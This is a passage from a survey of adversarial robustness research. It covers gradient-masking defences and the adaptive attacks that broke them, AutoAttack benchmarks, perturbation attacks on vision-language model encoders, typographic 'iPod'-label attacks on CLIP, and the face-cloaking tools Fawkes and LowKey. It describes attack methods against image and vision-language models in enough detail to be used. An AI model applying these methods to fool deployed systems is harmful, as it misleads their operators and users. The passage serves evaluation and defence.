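Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand white-box attacks. They excluded defences with mathematical proofs of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They could not disprove the claims made for the remaining two, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and Na and colleagues' variant of it.

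| Defence | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values as binary digits | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Purifying the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 45.8% | 47% |

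The figures come from different datasets and limits, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

The binary recoding shows how masking works. It turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the digits 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually leaves all ten digits the same, and a slightly larger one flips a digit, so the attacker has no smooth slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged to get the model's answer, but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. For defences that clean an image and return a very similar one, they could leave the cleaning step out of the gradient calculation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough over many steps.

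Some defences rely on randomness. If the defender resizes each image by an unpredictable amount, for example, a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages gradients over many random draws to find a perturbation that works for most of them. The developers of the resizing defence had dismissed a fuller version of this attack as computationally impossible.

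Combining a masking defence with adversarial training could give worse results than adversarial training alone, as it did for the binary-recoding model, which scored 30%. The attack used in training had found only weak perturbations, so the model had not learned to resist stronger ones.

There had been a warning sign in the developers' own results. Perturbations transferred from another model reduced the binary-recoding model's accuracy to 67%, while a direct white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs:

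- one-step attacks work better than repeated ones
- random guessing finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss
- a larger ε does not help the attacker
- even unlimited changes do not always fool the model

These signs soon became a checklist. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that a defence may pass the checklist and still depend on masking, because the list does not cover every case.

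### When adaptive tests were not enough

Researchers did start to test their defences more seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from three leading conferences, even though almost all had undergone such tests. They reduced most of them to the accuracy of a model with no defence.

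They needed no new techniques. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to choose the wrong loss function for the attack to maximise. If a high loss doesn't reliably mean a wrong answer, even a perfect search can fail.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network kept only its largest outputs and set the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image altered which outputs survived, so the prediction changed abruptly and the gradient did not show what a slightly larger change would do. Tramèr and colleagues note that when gradients are this unhelpful, an attacker with full access may do better with a black-box method.

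The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and where they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. The result is therefore not a failure rate for the whole field. But they fixed the selection before attacking and reported every case, so they did not leave out any defence that survived.

All thirteen teams had released their code or supplied it on request, and Tramèr and colleagues studied it for weak points. Publication made the flaws easier to find but did not create them. If the developers had kept their code private, they would have gone on reporting accuracies that were too high, and might have had no warning before somebody else worked out an attack. Twelve of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

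By mid-2025, AI agents had broken more than a third of the real defences in AutoAdvExBench. This suggests that Tramèr and colleagues went too far in concluding that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each has to fit its defence. Their reasoning still applies to any fixed set of attacks, which cannot be adjusted to fit each defence.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed set of attacks is a useful minimum test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which became the standard set. It combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to choose, so a developer cannot make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly.

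Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so it is useful against models that mask them. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. Croce and Hein found models on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

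RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. As *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes, it also lists each model's best known accuracy, the lowest that any attack has achieved. This matters because AutoAttack does not adapt to individual defences. A good score rules out many mistakes, but an attack designed for that model could still reduce its accuracy further.

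The scores have risen a good deal since 2017. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces some CIFAR-10 entries from March 2026, including a 2021 model with 88.74% accuracy on clean images and 66.10% under AutoAttack. The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) is by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose 2024 paper reported about 94% accuracy on clean images and about 74% under AutoAttack. Perturbations therefore reduce this model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with more than 40 for Mądry and colleagues' model.

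That is real progress, but a model that misclassifies about a quarter of perturbed photographs is not secure. The task is also easy by current standards, since the photographs are only 32 pixels wide and there are ten possible labels. Progress may also have slowed. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, draws on 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, none published after 2024. The 30 models it uses for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, are tested at an ε of only 4/255.

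### Larger changes, other limits and printed patches

Adversarial training covers only the perturbations in S. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit model at an ε of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack's ε was slightly larger. Colour photographs are harder to defend. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD have an AutoAttack accuracy of 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% that random guessing would give.

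An attacker might also limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value, and so alter a few pixels strongly and leave most alone. Mądry and colleagues' digit model kept considerable resistance to such attacks. But results are not as good in general, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several later studies in which PGD training protected mainly against the types of attack used in training.

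Adversarial patches, such as the imitation sticker that NVIDIA computed, are not bound by the ε limit, because the attacker can choose any colours inside the patch. In 2017 Brown and colleagues printed a patch that, when placed beside a banana, made a classifier label the banana as a toaster.

The linear model from earlier shows why training with a small ε may not help against patches. Suppose an attacker uses a patch to turn 50 of the 1,000 pixel values from mid-grey to fully black or white. Each value changes by 0.5, so the score falls by 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25, enough to change the label from cat to dog. Setting 600 weights to zero protected the model against small changes everywhere, but the attacker can place the patch over 50 pixels whose weights are not zero. To protect against patches, a developer has to include them in S and train on patches recomputed for the current model.

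An attacker cannot change a patch after printing it. If a developer photographs one on a road sign and trains the classifier on the pictures, that patch may stop working wherever it has been put up. The attacker then has to compute, print and put up a new one, which takes much longer than sending a new file. Training on known examples therefore probably gains the developer more time against printed patches than against digital perturbations.

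### Attacking only the image encoder

Vision-language models are a convenient target for attackers. Most contain a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers called embeddings. A small connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can use alongside the user's text. Developers often take the encoder from an existing model, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two openly available vision-language models, use the same CLIP encoder with different language models.

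Zini, Addad and Kapusta, in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026), computed their perturbations without using the language model. For a targeted attack, they chose an unrelated image and adjusted the original's pixels until its embedding was close to the other image's. In one example, the model described a tank as an ambulance. For an untargeted attack, they moved the embedding as far as possible from where it started.

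The attacker needs full access to the encoder but doesn't need the language model or the user's question. NVIDIA's traffic-light demonstration, by contrast, used the complete model and a known question. Attacking only the encoder is also faster. On the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, it took about 100 seconds, whereas an attack through the whole model had still not succeeded after 20 minutes.

The researchers attacked four open models with 1,000 pairs of randomly chosen photographs. A separate language model compared the resulting descriptions and judged whether each attack had worked. At an ε of 0.05 the results were:

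| Model | Encoder's share of all weights | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 93.0% |

The untargeted figures may be too high, because two correct descriptions of the same photograph can mention different things, and Zini and colleagues do not report how often the judge called descriptions of unaltered images different. An ε of 0.05 is also about 13/255, well above the usual 8/255. The largest ε in the study was 0.2 (51/255), and at that level it is hard to accept the claim that people would not notice the changes.

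The low targeted figure for Phi-3.5-Vision does not establish that the model is robust. The attack used only 50 steps and aimed at unrelated images, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Zini and colleagues argue that a perturbation computed on an open encoder would work against any system that uses the same one. That seems likely for an exact copy, but they left transfer between different models to future work. (Models with hidden weights raise further difficulties for the attacker.)

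### Making the encoder robust

If the encoder is the weak point, a developer can try replacing it with an adversarially trained one. Malik, Naseer and Khan tried this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026). They built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and tested each on captioning images and answering questions about them, using 500 images from each of six datasets.

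The attacker in their main tests had white-box access to the whole model, including the language model. The strongest attack ran a version of PGD against several correct captions or answers in turn, then attacked the most resistant images again with more precise arithmetic. The table shows average scores at an ε of 8/255. Caption scores measure how closely a caption matches human ones and can exceed 100, while answer scores are percentages.

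| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the rest | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

FARE trains the finished CLIP encoder on perturbed images while keeping its embeddings close to the originals, so a developer can put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining anything else. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to a fragile encoder's embeddings limits FARE's robustness. AdvXLCLIP-L learned from perturbed images during its original training on a huge collection of web images and captions. It is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so size does not explain the difference.

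An encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with only class labels scored just 7.3 for captions under attack, and did badly on clean images too. Training with captions seems to help because the encoder has to preserve details that a language model will need, most of which a class label leaves out. But AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more training data than the ImageNet encoder, so this comparison does not separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

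The order of training also mattered. Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to the connecting layer and language model of an ordinary LLaVA, with its original CLIP encoder. Its caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under attack were zero on both tasks. With the robust encoder, the same training raised both scores under attack. But when they also trained the robust encoder this way, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Apparently, a few rounds of adversarial training late in development cannot make up for the lack of a robust encoder, and training the encoder itself at that stage can reduce its robustness.

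Some protection carried over to perturbations larger than those used in training. The study also tested AdvXL-G, an encoder trained at an ε of 4/255. On one set of captions, it scored 108 on clean images, 96 under a simpler attack at 4/255 and 72 at 8/255. The strongest attack at 8/255 reduced the score to 45.

Nobody has yet reported testing these encoders against Zini and colleagues' attack, but there is some reason to expect them to do better than CLIP. In the version of LLaVA with the most adversarial training, the embeddings of an attacked image and its original had a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction, compared with 0.53 with CLIP. However, those attacks targeted the model's answers, and an attack aimed at the embeddings could move them further.

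### Cheaper defences for vision-language models

Training a robust encoder from web-scale data takes a lot of compute, so other researchers adapt existing encoders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, train CLIP's encoder to match each perturbed image to its full caption, and use a frozen copy of the original encoder to limit how much it changes. They report better robustness than FARE on classification, captioning and question answering. Their main results use an ε of 2/255, a quarter of Malik and colleagues' highest limit, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

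Other defences require no training and instead alter the image or its embedding while the model is in use, to try to undo the perturbation. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a January 2026 survey by Fu and Zhang, compares several of them with adversarial fine-tuning at an ε of only 1/255. On a set of pet photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% under attack. FARE, which uses adversarial fine-tuning, scored 79.4% on clean images and 31.1% under attack. COLA, which needs no training and shifts image embeddings back towards those of the class descriptions, scored 87.9% and 77.2%.

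Fu and Zhang conclude that training-free defences are more robust than fine-tuning, but the history of gradient masking is a good reason to doubt this. They used ten-step PGD and do not report adapting it to each defence. If they computed the perturbations on CLIP without COLA, the test shows only that COLA can undo an attack that was not designed against it. The purification defence that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had also looked strong until they attacked the purifier and the classifier together.

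Malik and colleagues were more careful with a similar defence. They added random noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA processed it, which raised its scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models. The noise still helped when they gave the attacker more information by averaging the attack over many noisy copies, the method that had defeated random defences in 2018. They call this a black-box defence, although their attacker has the model's weights and gradients and only lacks knowledge of what happens to the image before it reaches the model. They say the defence does not protect against an adaptive attacker with full white-box access.

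## Written words that mislead image models, and the role of data curation

Researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple and photographed it. CLIP, the company's model for matching pictures with captions, classified the apple as an iPod. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, called this a typographic attack, in which misleading text in an image causes a model to classify the image as what the text names instead of what the picture shows.

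The word "pizza" made CLIP label a dog as a pizza, and a few dollar signs made it label a poodle as a piggy bank, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" printed across it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks as a research topic.

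### Why CLIP reads

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each produces an embedding, and CLIP scores an image i against a caption t by the angle between the two:

s(i, t) = f(i) · g(t) / (‖f(i)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

Here f(i) is the image's embedding and g(t) is the caption's. Two embeddings at right angles score 0. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. Training raises each image's score with its own caption and lowers its score with other images' captions.

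This procedure doesn't specify which part of a picture the image encoder should use to match it to its caption. If the picture is a book cover and the caption is the book's title, the encoder can match them most reliably by recognizing the words on the cover.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and picks the caption that scores highest for the image. If the apple contributes a component of length 0.6 to the image's embedding and the written word "iPod" contributes one of length 0.8 at right angles to it, the image scores 0.6 for "apple" and 0.8 for "iPod". The classifier then chooses "iPod" even though the embedding still contains the apple. Real scores are lower and closer together, but the highest one still determines the label. Wording the captions more carefully reduces these errors considerably,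 which also suggests that the embedding retains information about the apple.

### An attack that anyone can copy

The attacker needs no gradient, surrogate model or software. Someone who sees the apple in a news story has learned the whole technique. If the developer retrains the model, the attacker can try another word in a few seconds with a pen.

People can see the words in the image, so the attack is most useful where nobody checks the image or where a written note looks normal. Developers can also use ordinary software to find text in a picture.

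### Text in web-scale training data

OpenAI attributed the weakness to training with images and text together. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for a more specific cause in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. They ran a text-reading program over all the images and found text in 54.6% of them. A third of all the images had what they call "parrot captions", in which at least one word also appears in the picture.

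Among images with text, 28% of caption words exactly matched words in the picture. The share rose to 56% when the researchers allowed for small spelling differences, which the text-reading program may have introduced.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, checked 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand and got similar results. Text inside the image matched the caption in about 40% of the pairs. In 20.7% of all pairs, the text was the only part of the image that matched, as on many book covers, and in 19.1% the picture also showed something relevant.

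Filtering with CLIP helped put these images containing text into LAION's dataset. LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to score each image against its caption and discarded pairs that scored below about 0.28. To see how much the text contributed, Lin and colleagues painted over it and scored the images again. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, much closer to the cut-off. When they painted over areas chosen without regard to the text, it fell only to 0.326. Many of the images would probably have been discarded without their text.

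In CC12M, a collection of images selected with written rules instead of CLIP, about 6% of caption words appear in the pictures, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

### What models learn from filtered data

Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models on different selections of 12 million LAION image-caption pairs. One type of model classified 36.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly when trained on a random selection, 40.9% when trained on images without text, and 12.9% when trained only on images containing text. The models trained only on images containing text were best at matching pictures of bare words to the words themselves.

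Text in an image did little harm if the caption didn't repeat it. In a smaller experiment with three million pairs, accuracy was 20.4% for a random selection and 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it. When every word of each caption appeared in its image, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Training on such captions teaches a model very little about what objects look like.

T-MARS, the filter that Maini and colleagues designed, tries to remove only the images in which text does all the work:

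1. A program finds the text in each image without reading it, which takes about a tenth of the computation.
2. It covers the text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. CLIP scores the covered image against the caption, and the filter discards the half of the collection with the lowest scores.

The developer then trains on the original images, with their text still visible. In the sample of 500, the filter removed 95 of the 103 images in which only the text matched the caption. It also removed about half of the images with both relevant text and relevant visual content, and a third of those with relevant visual content and no text.

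On a pool of 64 million LAION image-caption pairs, T-MARS raised a model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. Removing every image whose text overlapped its caption raised it to 29.1%. In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues found that pairs whose caption matched only the text in the image did as much harm as pairs with the wrong caption. Images with useful visual content helped about equally with or without text.

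These gains are in ordinary accuracy, which the filter was meant to improve, and don't show that the model resists typographic attacks. T-MARS keeps many images whose text repeats the caption, so a model trained on them can still learn to read text in images.

### The cost in reading

Lin and colleagues used BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions, to measure how much filtering reduces performance. They trained it first on three million LAION pairs, selected in different ways, and then on each task. Caption scores can exceed 100, and the other figures are percentages.

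| Task | Random selection | No text in images | Text in every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary photographs | 71.1 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| Questions that require reading | 15.4 | 13.7 | 19.1 |
| Captions for ordinary photographs | 115.6 | 116.2 | 108.9 |
| Captions that require reading | 53.7 | 41.5 | 92.1 |
| Finding an image from a caption that requires reading | 56.3 | 31.8 | 70.1 |

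Removing images with text from the training data barely improved performance on ordinary photographs, but it almost halved BLIP's success at finding images by their text. For a developer who wants a model for documents, shop signs or screenshots, the loss would far outweigh the gain.

The researchers also trained a full CLIP model on about 107 million LAION pairs in which their program had found no text in the image. It scored an average of 0.163 for matching pictures of bare words, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3%. But it had only about a quarter as much training data, so the lower accuracy may have little to do with the missing text.

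### New photographs of the attack

These experiments measure how well models read, which differs somewhat from how often a misleading label fools them. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the attack directly. Nine people using nine different phones photographed objects beside handwritten sticky notes in homes, shops and streets. The resulting dataset, also called SCAM, has 1,162 images covering 660 kinds of object and 206 misleading words or phrases.

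Each photograph comes in three versions. One has the handwritten note, one has the writing covered over in the note's colour, and one has the same words added back digitally. The scene stays the same, so any change in the model's answer comes from the writing. The model must choose between two labels, such as "clock" for the object and "taxi" for the note.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models. Handwritten notes reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital text reduced it by 36. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing would give 50%, so this model chose the answer written on the note about two-thirds of the time. Larger notes reduced accuracy more.

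The training data made a large difference. The following models have the same architecture, and all scored about 98% or more when the writing was covered.

| Training data | Accuracy with handwritten notes |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, a large pool of web images | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, captions chosen for overlap with ImageNet's labels | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |

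Filtering the training data with CLIP lowered the new model's accuracy under attack by 17.5 points. The filtering apparently passed on the weakness of OpenAI's model, even though the new model shared none of its weights. Developers who selected data this way were trying to improve quality, and they could not see the problem in ordinary accuracy.

The amount of training also matters. The same architecture scored 80.1% after training on one size of DataComp, another filtered collection, but 68.4% after training on a larger version. The notes barely lowered the accuracy of some models trained on the smallest pools, but those models identified only about three-quarters of the objects even when the writing was covered. They had probably not learned to read well enough for the notes to affect them.

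The encoder's training objective and patch size also seemed to matter. SigLIP, a CLIP-like model with a different training objective, averaged 75.8% under attack, compared with 69.0% for CLIP models trained on the same data. Encoders that divide the image into smaller patches were generally easier to fool, perhaps because they can resolve finer lettering. The number of weights in the encoder made no noticeable difference.

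### A larger language model helps, usually

The researchers gave the same two-way choice to twelve vision-language models. Some of the results were:

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
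| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All the LLaVA models use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. The largest reached 84.9%, so a language model can make up for much of the encoder's weakness. Westerhoff and colleagues credit the size and quality of the language model, but larger models did not always score higher. LLaVA did not improve between 7 and 13 billion weights, and Gemma got worse between 4 and 12 billion. The largest LLaVA also uses a different family of language model from the middle one, which may account for some of its advantage.

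Within the LLaVA family, the largest model was also the best at reading, so the trade-off in Lin and colleagues' experiments may be avoidable when a capable language model interprets the image. But Westerhoff and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kimura and colleagues, which found that models that were better at reading were more susceptible.

Replacing the encoder was less successful. The researchers built a LLaVA model around an encoder that, when tested alone, lost 25 points to handwritten notes, compared with 65 for the original encoder. Under attack, the new model scored 45.5%, while the original model scored 54.7%. The new model also did worse when the writing was covered. The test used one small language model and untuned training settings, so it doesn't rule out the approach, but the encoder's resistance did not automatically carry over to the full model. Adding "Do not get fooled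 by typographic attacks." to the question also made little difference.

The test may exaggerate the problem because it forces models to choose between two labels. Outside the test, an assistant asked about the picture could answer "a clock with a note that says taxi". The newest models in the study date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

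### Fine-tuning on labelled attacks

Retraining a model from scratch on filtered data takes a lot of compute. Training a finished model a little further on attack images with the correct labels takes less. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues did this in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), using pictures with digitally added text.

Further training can make a model forget other tasks, so the researchers blended the new weights with the old ones:

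θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. They chose α by testing the blended model on the new task and on a task the model could already do. Accuracy on real photographs of typographic attacks rose by 41 percentage points, although the test set had only 110 photographs.

Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui, also learns from labelled attacks but does not change CLIP's existing weights. It learns one extra token, which the developer inserts into the caption for each label.

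### Switching off the parts that read

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change CLIP without further training. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and keeps a separate summary, which becomes the image's embedding. Components called attention heads copy information from the patches into the summary, layer by layer. The researchers found that information about objects built up gradually through the layers, while information about written words appeared abruptly in the second half.

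To find the heads responsible, they added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had originally contained little or none. For each photograph, they calculated how much of a head's attention went to the patches with text:

T = Σ_{patches with text} A / Σ_{all patches} A

A is the weight the head gives a patch when updating the summary. If text covers the bottom two rows of a 14 by 14 grid, a head that attends equally to every patch scores 28/196, or about 0.14. A few heads scored far higher than the rest.

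Dyslexify goes through the heads from the highest score down and blocks each one from writing to the summary. It keeps the change if accuracy on attack images improves, and stops before ordinary accuracy falls by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, it switched off 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy on images with digitally added text rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

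Hufe and colleagues compared their method with Defense-Prefix on a larger CLIP model. The first three rows show accuracy on photographs of handwritten notes, and the others on ordinary images.

| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling (180 photographs) | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT (110 photographs) | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
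| ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Dyslexify did better on the largest set of attacks, and Defense-Prefix did much better on one of the small ones, so neither is clearly superior. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, added text reduced accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

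Like filtering, Dyslexify makes models worse at reading. Their accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the number of possible words. Hufe and colleagues accept this and recommend the altered models only where reading isn't needed.

For those uses, an even simpler defence is to blur any text in an image before CLIP processes it. Hufe and colleagues tested a program that finds and blurs the text automatically. On digitally added text, it beat Dyslexify at all five model sizes, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. They object that the program has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once the attention heads are switched off. The program could also miss unusual lettering, since their test used only three common fonts.

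Many vision-language models, including LLaVA, take information directly from the image patches as well as from the summary. Text can therefore reach the language model even if no attention head writes it to the summary, so Dyslexify may protect these models much less.

It seems possible to test Dyslexify with an adaptive attack, although Hufe and colleagues argue that this is impossible because written text gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Without a gradient, an attacker can still try different words, sizes, positions and styles of writing and keep whichever works best, much as Square Attack does with pixels. The reported accuracies come from text that nobody had adjusted to defeat the defence, so a determined attacker would probably lower them.

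### Whether the famous examples are now harmless

A recent model that recognises the apple in the 2021 photograph may have been trained on the picture and an article explaining the trick, which would be like training on a stored pixel perturbation. Its correct answer is therefore very weak evidence that it would recognise a different object with a new label.

The photographs in SCAM are a better test because the version of GPT-4o tested could not have learned them from the published dataset. That version dates from August 2024, and Westerhoff and colleagues published the photographs in April 2025. Its score of 96.8% is therefore good evidence that it can resist labels it has not seen before.

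The scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout show no sign of a large advantage from memorising published attacks, which should raise scores on older photographs. GPT-4o mini scored 85.2% on RTA-100, which had been public since 2023, and 84.7% on the newer SCAM. Llama 4 Scout scored slightly lower on RTA-100 than on SCAM, with 86.2% compared with 88.1%. The two sets may differ in difficulty.

Results from the defences support the same conclusion. Ilharco and colleagues trained on digital text and saw a large improvement on photographs of handwriting. Hufe and colleagues' method, Dyslexify, also used digital text to choose which attention heads to switch off, and their models improved on all three sets of handwritten notes. Dyslexify doesn't train the model on any pictures, so it cannot have taught the model to recognise particular ones.

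Some models resist new labels, but the fame of the old examples doesn't explain this well. Gemma 3 came out four years after the apple photograph, and its 12-billion-parameter version still chose the wrong label for 48% of SCAM's photographs. Its developers may have included the apple photograph in its training data. A tester could check whether a model merely remembers that picture by keeping the apple and writing a different word on the label.

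## Face cloaks: Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes and LowKey are free tools for cloaking faces in photographs. Their cloaks have to keep working for years, because a user who posts a cloaked photograph can't change the copy a company has already downloaded, whereas someone who fools a model with a written label can write a new one the next day.

Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes in July 2020, about six months after the New York Times reported that Clearview AI had collected more than three billion online photographs to build a face-recognition service. Users had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). Researchers at the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy released LowKey in January 2021.

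### How a cloak moves a face

A face-recognition system uses a neural network called a feature extractor to turn each photograph into an embedding, also called a feature vector. Photographs of the same person get vectors that lie closer together than those of different people. The system's operator keeps a gallery of photographs labelled with people's names. To identify someone in a new photograph, perhaps from a security camera, the system finds the gallery photograph with the nearest vector and returns the name on its label.

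Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The vectors of Alice's ordinary photographs lie near (0, 0) and Bob's lie near (4, 0). Alice cloaks every picture she posts, which moves her gallery vectors to (10, 0). A camera then takes an uncloaked photograph of her, and its vector is (1, 0). This is 3 units from Bob's vectors and 9 from Alice's cloaked ones, so the system identifies her as Bob.

The cloak works here because somebody else is nearer, which is more likely when the system covers many people. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reports that protection rose in tests from 68% when the model covered two people to over 99% when it covered more than six.

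Fawkes first picks another person whose pictures lie far from the owner's. For each of the owner's photographs, it then solves:

min_δ Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ

Here x is the owner's photograph, x_T is a photograph of the other person, Φ is a surrogate feature extractor and δ is the cloak. Fawkes moves the owner's feature vector as close as it can to the other person's. ρ limits a measure of how different two pictures look to people, whereas ordinary PGD limits the change to each pixel value.

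LowKey has no target person. It pushes each photograph away from its own original position, as Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) describe in *LowKey*. In simplified form, it maximises:

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖² + ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(G(x′))‖² ] − α · P(x, x′)

The cloaked photograph is x′, the n surrogate extractors are f₁ to fₙ, and G blurs the photograph. P measures the visible difference between the original and cloaked photographs, and α is the weight given to that difference. LowKey uses four surrogates so that the cloak is more likely to transfer to other extractors, and includes the blurred version so that smoothing the photograph does not remove the protection.

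### What the two teams claimed

Shan and colleagues reported protection of at least 95%, whether the model trainer reused an existing feature extractor or trained a model from scratch. Cloaks computed on an ordinary surrogate lost much of their effect when the trainer used a different extractor. The researchers solved this by computing cloaks on adversarially trained surrogates.

The Fawkes team also tested three commercial services with 82 photographs of one of its members, uploading 50 cloaked photographs and using the other 32, uncloaked, as the test set. With the improved cloaks, Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Face++ all failed to recognise any of the 32. Cloaks made with an ordinary surrogate model gave 100% protection against Azure, 34% against Amazon and none against Face++.

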